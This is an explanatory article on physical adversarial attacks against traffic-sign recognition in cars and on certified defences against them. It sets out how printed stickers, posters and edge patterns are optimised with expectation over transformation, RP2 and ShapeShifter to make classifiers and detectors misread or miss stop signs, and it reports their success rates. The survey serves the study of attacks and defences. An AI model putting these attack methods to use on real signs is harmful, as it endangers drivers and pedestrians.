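# Certified robustness of traffic-sign recognition to physical adversarial perturbations

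## How cars read traffic signs, and what "certified" means

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) uses a car's camera and software to find road signs and report their meaning to the driver or to the system that controls the car's speed. It runs almost entirely on deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled example images instead of following written rules. Since 2017, researchers have shown that printed stickers and posters can make these networks misread or miss a sign. Some later defences come with a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no change within a stated set can alter the output for a given image.

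Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is now common in cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence of TSR cameras in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. European Union rules require intelligent speed assistance in all new cars sold from July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. The system must tell the driver the speed limit and either warn of speeding or control the speed. It may also get the limit from map data, so the rules do not make every car depend on its camera alone.

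### From camera to dashboard

*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides traffic-sign recognition into image acquisition, preprocessing, detection and classification. In a moving car, the software must also reconcile many frames of the same sign and then act on the result.

The camera sets its exposure automatically. Each point on a typical sensor records a single colour, and software estimates the other two to produce a colour picture. Mistakes made at this stage carry through to the final reading of the sign. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) traced more than 15% of the errors of the best network they tested to one diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. The network misread half of the images of that sign, those in which overexposure had washed out the yellow centre.

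A detector searches the whole camera frame, draws a box around each sign and identifies it. One-stage detectors such as YOLO do this in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions before examining each one, and have a reputation for accuracy. Many research systems use a separate network, called a classifier, to identify the sign. Software cuts the box out of the frame, rescales it to a fixed size, often only 32 by 32 pixels, and passes it to the classifier. The classifier computes a score for every class of sign it can recognize and returns the class with the highest score.

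One drive past a sign produces many such images, between about 5 and 250 in the recordings of Stallkamp and colleagues. Ordinary object tracking retains a detection for up to about three seconds, but three of the four commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position, which is called spatial memorization. The timing of the display also depended on the type of sign. A new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, whereas a stop sign has to appear before the car reaches it to be useful.

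Some cars respond to the signs they recognize. According to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of Tesla's Model 3 manual, the car shows a notice and slows to a halt when it detects a stop sign, provided the driver has switched on the function and is using cruise control or automatic steering. Model Y drivers can touch the displayed speed limit to make it their cruising speed, according to Tesla's *Speed Assist*.

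How much a misread sign matters depends partly on what other information the car has. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes sign recognition as especially vulnerable because other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with lasers, cannot correct the camera. Maps can help to some extent. According to Polestar's *Road sign information*, the Polestar 2 uses both camera and map data to display signs, and its software prioritizes one or the other depending on the situation. But Tesla warns that even its latest maps omit some stop signs, and its *Speed Assist* chapter for the Model S lists incorrect or outdated speed limits in the map data among the causes of error. Manufacturers do not publish the software that turns these inputs into a displayed sign, so outside researchers can see what appears on the dashboard but have to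 guess at the steps that produced it.

### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input designed to make the network make a mistake. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file. A physical adversarial perturbation alters the sign or its lighting, so it must still work after the camera has captured the image and the image has been processed. The car's position and the light also vary, so attackers can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to optimise one pattern for its average effect over randomly sampled viewing conditions.

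Most physical attacks on signs use printed material. In a patch attack, the attacker may choose every pixel within a bounded region; the usual example is a sticker. A poster attack covers or replaces the whole face of the sign with a printed sheet.

Attacks differ in the error they aim to cause. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. A misclassification attack makes the system find a sign but give it the wrong name. Pavlitska and colleagues reproduce an example in which a research classifier took a stop sign with stickers for a speed limit of 45.

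Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target model, including its internal weights, which lets the attacker compute how each pixel affects the output. Since carmakers keep their models secret, an attack on a commercial car is usually a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the pattern on a substitute model and tries it on the unknown one. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the target's defence. Many defences that looked sound against older attacks have failed against adaptive ones, which is the main reason researchers seek proofs.

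A threat model specifies in advance exactly which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows one square patch covering 2.4% of the image's pixels, anywhere in the image and in any colours. This excludes two stickers or a single long, thin one.

### Two collections of signs

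Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp and colleagues compiled from about ten hours of daytime video, contains 51,840 images in 43 classes. The best network in their 2011 competition classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human, so recognizing unaltered signs has long ceased to be the difficulty. Each physical sign contributes 30 images, all in either the training set or the test set. The 12,630 test images therefore show only about 421 different signs.

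The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the GTSRB benchmark, supplies one sign per image, already cropped with a margin of about 10%. GTSRB therefore tests classifiers. It can't measure hiding attacks, which try to keep a detector from finding the sign, because the sign in each image has already been located.

UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* covers American roads, with 7,855 labelled signs of 47 types on 6,610 video frames, some in colour and some in grey. The smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels. The dataset gives each sign's position in the full frame, so it can be used for detectors as well as classifiers, but the best-known attack studies use a reduced version for classifiers. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, kept the 16 sign types with the best images, which left 3,509 images for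 training and 1,148 for validation. Following earlier work, their main test of stop-sign attacks used 40 stop signs, so each image changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

### Measuring a change

Many threat models limit the size of a change, which can be measured in more than one way. Suppose an image has just two grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the scale that *DARTS* (Sitawarin et al., 2018) uses for GTSRB images. An attacker brightens one pixel by 0.03 and the other by 0.04.

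- The L-infinity measure is the largest single change: 0.04.
- The L2 measure is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

If the attacker leaves one pixel alone and brightens the other by 0.5, both measures equal 0.5.

The two measures can give very different sizes for the same change to a full image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, three per pixel. A shift of 0.03 in every value, which a person would hardly notice, has an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.7. A 5-by-5 sticker that turns black into white changes only 75 values, but it changes each by 1, the maximum, so its L-infinity size is 1 and its L2 size is about 8.7. A limit tight enough to keep changes invisible therefore rules out any bold sticker. Patch threat models instead limit the area of the change but not its strength.

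### What a test can show and what a proof can show

*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts testing a classifier against a fixed set of attacks with certifying it against every change in the threat model, including changes nobody has thought of. Passing the tests only shows that the classifier withstands the attacks that were tried. Running more tests cannot provide the same guarantee as a certificate, because there are too many possible changes to try. A 5-by-5 patch fits into a 32-by-32 image in 784 positions, and each of its 75 colour values can take 256 levels, so there are around 10^183 patched versions of a single photograph.

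A proof has to cover every possible patch of the permitted size. Saxena and colleagues use PatchCleanser, a defence that classifies copies of the image with parts masked out (double masking). If the classifier labels all 666 masked copies correctly, a theorem guarantees that no such patch, whatever its position or colours, can change PatchCleanser's output.

A certificate guarantees only that the output will stay the same, so a wrong classification can also be certified. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies. A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists, because the image may be safe even if the method is too weak to prove it.

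What one would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Under an L-infinity limit, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes, checking every change to an image is in general computationally intractable. But two measurable numbers enclose it. Every certified image belongs to the robust share, so certified accuracy can only be too low. Every image on which some attack succeeds lies outside that share, so accuracy under the attacks tried, known as empirical robust accuracy, can only be too high:

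certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

If the certified figure ever exceeded the empirical one, there would be an error in the proof or its implementation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both figures for a series of limits, and the empirical one is higher each time. The empirical figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack can leave it too high. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a new attack and a standard one gave upper bounds more than 22% apart for the same classifier of handwritten digits.

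Saxena and colleagues' results on 2,000 GTSRB test images show how wide the interval can be. Their best classifier, trained on partly masked signs, reached a certified accuracy of 60.0% and an accuracy of 85.7% under the patches they tried. This means 1,200 images are provably safe from any patch in the threat model, 286 were misclassified in the trial, and the status of the other 514 is unknown. The 85.7% probably overstates the classifier's robustness, because the attack was not adaptive. It targeted the undefended classifier and placed each patch at one random position, although the threat model lets the attacker pick the worst position. A better attack could lower the figure, but not below 60.0% if the proof is right. With a normally trained classifier, the same defence reached 74.6% under the patches but a certified accuracy of only 4.8%, so a reader could not tell from the first figure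 alone how little was proved.

### Four views and three questions

Eykholt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* that the threat is real. They fooled research classifiers with stickers and posters at several distances and angles. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) makes the same case with printed patches along the edges of signs. Others think that working systems resist such patterns. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that standard detectors withstood the stop-sign attacks of the day. Wang and colleagues' tests on cars support this view in part, since the attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle but succeeded in every run of the other two. Wu and colleagues represent the view that training and testing on simulated attacks gives enough protection. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal,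 who published PatchCleanser in 2022, and Saxena and colleagues hold that robustness can be proved.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether EOT, which averages over sampled viewing conditions, can support a proof that has to hold for every condition in its set. The second is whether a threat model such as "one square patch" covers what a person with a printer and a ladder can do to a sign. The third is whether a guarantee proved for one image, usually cropped in advance, still holds when a car sees the sign in dozens of frames and processes them with a detector and a memory that the proof leaves out.

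## How printed patterns are trained to survive distance, angle and light

Researchers who consider printed attacks a real threat base that view more on a training method than on any particular sticker. The earliest adversarial perturbations worked on a single image file and usually failed once printed and photographed from another position. In 2017 and 2018, several groups accounted for changes in camera position when computing the perturbation. New attacks on traffic signs still train patterns this way.

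### Why a pattern made for one photograph fails

A digital attack starts with a photograph x and searches for an altered version x′ that the classifier will assign to a class c of the attacker's choice. A white-box attacker tries to maximise log P(c | x′), where P(c | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, while keeping the size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖, below a limit ε. The attacker alters the image in many small steps along the gradient, which is the rate at which log P(c | x′) rises with a small change to each pixel.

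The gradient is valid for only one arrangement of pixels. When the camera moves closer, a printed dot covers more pixels. When the camera moves sideways, the dot lands on other pixels, which the network weights differently, so it may lower a score it used to raise. Light and camera noise also change the colours. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites two earlier studies in which standard patterns often lost their effect after minor changes of this sort.

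Printed patterns had fooled classifiers under easier conditions. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed images that carried QR codes as guide marks, then warped, cropped and rescaled each photograph back to the original square before classifying it. This removed much of the distortion that a moving car would introduce.

A toy example shows both the problem and the remedy. Suppose the pattern consists of two numbers, each between −1 and 1, and a high score means that the attack works. From the first viewpoint, the network's weights are (3, −1), so the score is three times the first number minus the second. From the second viewpoint, the weights are (−1, 3), as they would be if the pattern appeared upside down and its two numbers changed places.

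An attacker who considers only the first viewpoint will choose the pattern (1, −1), which scores 3 + 1 = 4 from there but −1 − 3 = −4, the worst possible score, from the second. An attacker who considers both will maximise the average score, which has weights (1, 1), and choose the pattern (1, 1). This pattern scores 3 − 1 = 2 from the first viewpoint and −1 + 3 = 2 from the second.

The compromise gives the attacker only half of the best score. To reach 4 from both viewpoints, the pattern would have to be (2, 2), twice the permitted strength. Real patterns behave similarly. Athalye and colleagues report that withstanding rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller change to the image than withstanding rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Sometimes no compromise exists. If the two viewpoints had the weights (3, −1) and (−3, 1), any gain from one would be an equal loss from the other.

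### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues turned this averaging into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, shifts and changes of brightness. Each transformation t turns the attacker's pattern x′ into the picture t(x′) that reaches the classifier. EOT then looks for the x′ that maximises

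E[ log P(c | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where E stands for the average over transformations drawn at random from T. The first term is the expected log-probability of the target class. The second is the expected visual distance d between the altered object and the original, and the number λ sets how heavily visible changes count against the pattern. Athalye and colleagues measured d in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. They compared the transformed pictures, t(x′) with t(x), because a change to the pattern matters only as far as it shows in the picture.

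The logarithm affects which pattern EOT selects. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.9 from the front and 0.001 from the side, while another gives it 0.3 from both. The first has the higher average probability, 0.45 against 0.3, but its average logarithm is −3.5, against −1.2 for the second. EOT therefore selects the second pattern, which works moderately well from both angles.

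The program can't compute an average over infinitely many views exactly, so it estimates it from random samples. At each gradient step, it applies new random transformations to the current pattern, computes a gradient for each resulting picture and averages the gradients. It then moves the pattern a little in the average direction and clips the colours to their valid range. Because the transformations change at each step, the pattern can't become suited to only a few particular views.

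For this to work, the program must know how a change in the pattern alters the picture. With a solid object that looks difficult, because a 3D renderer lies between the two. Athalye and colleagues observed that once the pose and the lighting are fixed, simple rendering is a linear map:

picture = Mx + b

Here x lists the colour values of the object's surface. The matrix M contains how much each surface point contributes to each pixel of the picture, and b contains everything that doesn't depend on the surface, such as the background. To convert a gradient for the picture into one for the surface, the program multiplies it by M with its rows and columns exchanged. In the toy example, the network's weights are always (3, −1), and for the upside-down view M swaps them to give (−1, 3). Each new pose needs a new M and b, so Athalye and colleagues saved computing time by reusing up to 32 of each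 step's 40 poses from the step before.

Flat prints need only the simpler form t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A covers changes such as rotation and scaling. The program drew its transformations uniformly, except for the noise itself, from ranges listed in the paper. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Change | Flat images | Rendered objects | 3D-printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
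| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Shift | anywhere within the image | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | – | solid colours, 0.1 to 1.0 | solid colours, 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
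| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

The lighting ranges are wide, with the strongest light four times the weakest, but the distance ranges are narrow. The farthest camera is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas a car that approaches a sign from 40 feet to 5 feet reduces the distance by a factor of eight. EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen ranges, so these settings alone are little evidence of how well a pattern would work as a car drives past a sign.

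The method worked very well within these ranges. Athalye and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large set of everyday images, and chose a random target class for each. They tested every altered photograph under 1,000 new random transformations. Inception-v3, a standard network, classified the altered photographs as the target class in 96.4% of trials on average and as the correct class in 0.9%. Under the same transformations, it classified the unaltered photographs correctly in 70.0% of trials and as the target class in 0.01%, so the pattern, not the distortion alone, caused the target-class errors.

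The test on solid objects used 10 computer models, including a turtle, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target classes each. The 200 resulting objects were classified as their target class in 83.4% of random poses on average. Results varied much more than for flat images, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points against 4.4, and a minority of objects did badly.

They also had two objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each while moving around them. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It called the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. It always recognized unaltered prints of both. The printer reproduced colours badly, but the patterns still worked because the training had included colour errors of about that size. Two objects are a small sample, and the photographer chose the viewpoints instead of drawing them at random.

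Athalye and colleagues found that solid objects, such as the turtle, generally need a larger change than flat images, which makes their result more worrying for road signs, since signs are flat. Their work also undermines the defence of randomly rotating, rescaling or blurring each camera image before classifying it. An attacker can add these random changes to T and train against them, and Athalye and colleagues report that EOT defeated several published defences of this type.

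### Robust Physical Perturbations

While Athalye and colleagues were working on turtles, another group developed a method for real road signs. In Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the method is called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It also averages over viewing conditions, but it adds terms for the limits under which someone altering a real sign has to work. RP2 looks for the change δ that minimises

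λ · ‖mask · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(mask · δ)), c ) ]

The mask is a grid of ones and zeros that marks where the pattern can change the image. It keeps the pattern on the sign, because an attacker can alter the sign but not the background. It can also make the pattern look ordinary, and Eykholt and colleagues shaped some masks like graffiti, which drivers expect to see on signs and tend to ignore. They first did a trial run over the whole sign to estimate where the classifier was most sensitive, then placed the masks there.

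The non-printability score (NPS) comes from earlier work by Sharif and colleagues on eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, then sums the products. A printable colour is at distance zero from itself, so its product is zero. Suppose a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1). A medium grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a light grey of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the optimisation would push both towards black or white. EOT instead accounts for colour errors by treating them as one more random transformation.

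The last term contains the average. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under some viewing condition, f is the classifier, and J is a loss that shrinks as the output approaches the target class c. The alignment function Tᵢ moves, tilts and rotates the pattern to match the sign in picture xᵢ.

EOT simulates all its views, while RP2 combines real photographs with synthetic changes. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs at different distances and angles and in different light, then added synthetic crops, brightness changes and distortions. They argue that synthetic changes alone can miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues object that an attacker must take and prepare many photographs for each new pattern, and that the approach doesn't carry over to three-dimensional objects. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same sign, so the dispute remains open. When the RP2 group later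 attacked detectors, it simulated rotation and position because aligning the pattern with real photographs had become too complicated.

Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on two classifiers of their own. LISA-CNN recognized 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, which they trained on German signs but with American stop signs replacing the German ones, reached 95.7%. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, ranging from 5 to 40 feet and 0° to 60°. They used the widest angles only at 5 feet, and from 25 feet onward the camera faced the sign directly. These positions roughly match the view from an approaching car, where a roadside sign appears at a wide angle only when the car is close.

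In the drive-by tests, a car with a phone camera fixed to it started about 250 feet from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph. The classifier labelled every tenth frame. A misreading counted only if the classifier had read the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

| Pattern | Classifier | Intended reading | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
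| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-like lettering on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Poster with an altered right-turn arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Each pattern was tested in 15 photographs, so one photograph changes its score by 6.7 percentage points. The poster and the black and white stickers both had perfect scores, but the classifier's confidence in "speed limit 45" averaged about 81% for the poster and dropped as low as 37% for the stickers. In that lowest case, its confidence in "stop" was 31%, so a slightly different photograph might have been classified differently.

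Cropping affects the results more. Eykholt and colleagues first cropped the signs by hand to match the training images. They later repeated the sticker test with partly random crops that still contained most of the sign. The rate of "speed limit 45" readings on LISA-CNN fell from 100% to 70%, and "speed limit 80" readings on GTSRB-CNN fell from 80% to 60%. An attacker can't control how a car's software crops the sign, so the lower figures are a better guide to how often the attack would produce the intended reading on the road. However, the classifiers still failed to report a stop sign in 90% and 100% of the random crops, and a driver who relies on the car to stop is little safer if the software reports a wrong sign other than the one the attacker chose.

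### From classifiers to detectors

Detectors at first seemed protected because they must find a sign before naming it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected the RP2 signs about as well as real ones. The RP2 group replied with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), a short demonstration in which YOLO v2 detected a stickered stop sign only once the camera was close to it.

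Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because they make many predictions at once. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. Any of these boxes could detect the sign, so an attack that hides it must suppress them all. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the loss in RP2 with the highest probability of "stop sign" in any box. Minimising this loss lowers whichever box's probability is currently highest, until none reaches the detection threshold.

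Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another place in the image. This is the single-viewpoint problem again, since a different position involves different cells and different weights. They used the same remedy as before, placing and rotating the sign at random at every step. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, because coarse blocks of colour remain visible at distances where fine speckle blurs away.

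The patterns were tested by filming a stop sign during an approach from 30 feet and counting the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign. They had been optimised on YOLO v2, so the results for Faster R-CNN show how well they transfer to a different model.

| Pattern and place | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Two stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
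| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

These rates count every frame without a detection, including any in which the detector would have missed an unaltered sign, so they may overstate the pattern's effect. The decline outdoors is still clear. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles hid the details the attack depends on, leaving only the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible. The stickers also failed when they began to leave the camera's field of view before the rest of the sign did. In a preliminary appearing attack, stickers on a wall and a cupboard produced false stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

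Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, had meanwhile adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN. Several of the regions that this two-stage detector proposes can cover the same sign, so ShapeShifter averages the loss over all the regions as well as over random backgrounds and transformations:

E[ (1/m) · Σ L(region i, c) ] + k · ‖x′ − x‖²

Here m is the number of proposed regions, L is the classification loss for one region, and k sets the weight of visible changes. The detector's removal of surplus regions has no usable gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage normally, treated the remaining regions as fixed and attacked only the second stage, repeating this at every step of the attack. They altered only the red area, not the white lettering, so that people could still read the sign.

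The drive-by tests took place in a parking lot, with an unaltered stop sign beside the altered one as a control. A car approached from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 mph, once for each of three patterns. Faster R-CNN found the control in every frame. It recognized the altered signs in one frame out of 1,217. Of the 405 frames showing the pattern meant to be detected as a person, Faster R-CNN detected a person in 190 and nothing at the sign in 214.

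This is some of the strongest evidence for the attack, because the control rules out poor visibility as the explanation. However, it comes from three drives with one detector, and neighbouring video frames are too similar to count as separate trials. A second, less conspicuous set of patterns did much worse in indoor photographs. The one for "person" succeeded in 13% of them, compared with 87% for the bolder version. At 60°, the widest angle tested, the detector recognized all three bold patterns as stop signs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the patterns' training, which had not simulated the distortion at such angles.

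The failure at 60° shows how much EOT depends on the attacker's model of physical conditions. In *Talk Proposal* (2019), the ShapeShifter team wrote that the process would be straightforward if one could model the real transformations accurately, but in practice they often had to go back and forth between design, printing and testing.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried to extend the range in *Seeing isn't Believing* by training hiding patterns to disturb the detector's internal features as well as its final output. They also replaced arbitrary backgrounds with photographs of plausible places, such as roadsides. Detectors learn what usually surrounds a stop sign, including its pole, and find the sign more easily in that setting. Training with realistic backgrounds therefore reveals when a pattern works only against an odd background, so the program can correct it.

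One method for appearing attacks nests one pattern inside another. From far away, the whole poster covers only a few pixels and acts as a single pattern. From nearby, its centre alone is large enough to fool the detector. Training updates the whole poster when it appears small and only the centre when it appears large, so each part specialises in its own range of distances.

Zhao and colleagues filmed a real stop sign outdoors at 5 to 25 metres and at angles of up to 60°, on a cloudy and a sunny day. Stickers covering 20% to 25% of the sign hid it from YOLO v3 in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. The rate was 83% at 60° and 60% from straight ahead. YOLO v3 detected the unaltered sign nearly as well at wide angles, so a weak detector doesn't explain the stickers' success there. Detectors have more trouble with small signs, which partly explains the higher rate at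 long distances. Those distances matter most for a driver. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, so a car travelling at that speed can't stop in time if it first detects the sign at 10 metres.

Weather had the opposite effect on the appearing attack. On the cloudy day, the poster produced a false stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. In sunshine, its success rate fell rapidly beyond 15 metres, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to reflections. Even attackers with complete knowledge of the detector evidently could not yet make a single pattern that worked in all conditions.

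All three detector studies used general-purpose models trained on COCO, a collection of everyday images with 80 object classes. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that a YOLO model trained on COCO can recognize only one traffic sign, the stop sign. Chen and colleagues concede that a real safety system would have little need to recognize sports balls. The studies show that searching the whole image does not in itself protect a network from a trained pattern.

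### Thin patterns along the edge

Attacks have multiplied since then. The survey by Pavlitska and colleagues lists 19 published between 2017 and 2023 and marks 15 of them as tested in the real world. Many of the newer ones are designed to look harmless, by imitating scrawls or shadows or by using light instead of print. One reason is that a large printed poster with strange colours may not stay on the sign until the target drives past.

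*The Outline of Deception*, from 2025, confines the pattern to a narrow ring along the sign's edge and leaves the numbers and symbols untouched. The ring is 4% as wide as the image and covers less than 10% of its pixels on average. A neural network generates the pattern, which is meant to match the colours and texture of the surrounding sign. To make the pattern robust, EOT applies four random transformations at each step: rotation by up to 15° either way, scaling by 0.9 to 1.1, brightness by 0.8 to 1.2 and contrast by 0.9 to 1.1. The attack only lowers the score of the correct class, which is easier than making the classifier choose a particular wrong one.

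On image files, the rings' highest success rates against four sign classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%. For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs and photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, at angles of up to 15°. The classifier for which they had made the patterns misread 78.3% of the photographs, and three other classifiers misread between 43.3% and 51.7%. All four had read the unaltered prints correctly.

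The prints were on A4 paper, which is 21 centimetres wide, while an American stop sign is about 76 centimetres wide. A print that filled the width of the sheet would look as large at 1.5 metres as a full-sized stop sign at about 5.4 metres. The test therefore covered the last moments of an approach, and success was already declining with distance. It would probably keep declining farther away, because when a sign is only 25 pixels wide in the camera image, a ring whose thickness is 4% of the sign's width is one pixel thick, and little of its colour pattern can survive. The published results don't include a full-sized sign or a moving car.

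Thin rings are harder to notice than posters, at least by the paper's computed measures of image similarity, so they may be the more realistic threat. But they lack the large areas of strong colour that did much to make the earlier attacks work at a distance. Chen and colleagues met the same trade-off in 2018, when their less conspicuous patterns failed in most indoor photographs.

A transfer attack, the usual kind against cars on the market, loses even more of its success. The edge patterns lost at least about a third of their success on unfamiliar classifiers, and the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' outdoor stickers dropped from 63.5% to 18.9% when the detector changed. ShapeShifter's pattern for "person" hid the stop sign from two other detectors in at least 13 of 15 photographs, but four others still detected it in at least 11. Zhao and colleagues did better, with success rates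 of up to 72% outdoors on detectors not used in training. Transfer is possible but erratic, and an attacker can't tell in advance which kind of model a car contains, which is one reason tests on commercial cars have produced such uneven results.

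## The case that working cars resist printed patterns

The sceptical view dates from the summer of 2017, when EOT was new and the known printed attacks had all targeted classifiers. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) suspected that those attacks worked only because the camera stayed at about the same distance from the print. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car window and altered them with three standard attacks, none of which averaged over viewpoints. They used 100 of the photographs to attack the detector YOLO and another 30 to attack their own sign classifier. They then cropped the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

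The table gives the share of prints in which YOLO detected a stop sign, for the patterns made to fool YOLO itself.

| Printed sign | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Single-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack (20 small steps) | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack (a more refined search) | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger attacks roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres and had no visible effect at 1.5 metres, where their fine speckle blurred away. The classifier patterns were coarser, and one worked better from farther away, with YOLO detecting 47% of its prints at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres. So each pattern had a distance at which it worked best, and an approaching car passes through that distance quickly. Lu and colleagues argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would correct the few frames the detector got wrong.

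They also mounted a camera on the windscreen and drove towards a real stop sign covered with their posters. In one run, YOLO misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in all the others.

This was weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so tests at that distance could show little about whether a pattern hides a sign. Lu and colleagues also conceded that their attack targeted all of YOLO's outputs instead of concentrating on the stop-sign score. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, and expected the problem to become a curiosity only if nobody could.

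*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* explains why the stickers made by Eykholt and colleagues, which fooled classifiers from many positions, didn't settle whether printed patterns would fool a working car. Cropping a sign closely and rescaling it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the change in size and slant that a moving camera produces. A detector draws its boxes less accurately, so the pattern's position within the box varies, and it also processes the sign's surroundings. The paper adds that a pattern that works from every distance and angle must cause the same error across many related images, and it isn't obvious why a network that is usually right would make that error so consistently. One possible explanation, which the paper calls unproven, is that training teaches networks to treat different views of an object alike, which could carry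 their errors from one view to the next.

Two months later, three of the four authors reported fooling a detector themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They filmed approaches to stop signs and searched for patterns that lowered the average stop-sign score over many frames, much as EOT does. When they inserted three such patterns into the videos digitally, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 12 of 260 frames, down from all 260. The printed versions were much less effective. Two had no clear effect, and the third, an extreme pattern over the whole sign, cut detection to 37% of frames, against 74% for a real sign nearby. The real sign was 20 inches wide and the prints were 30, so this comparison probably understates the patterns' effect. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

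The detector attacks of 2018, including ShapeShifter, then established that printed patterns can fool detectors. But sceptics could still argue, with good reason, that the patterns that worked were large and conspicuous, and that a pattern can fool a detector in many frames without fooling the car.

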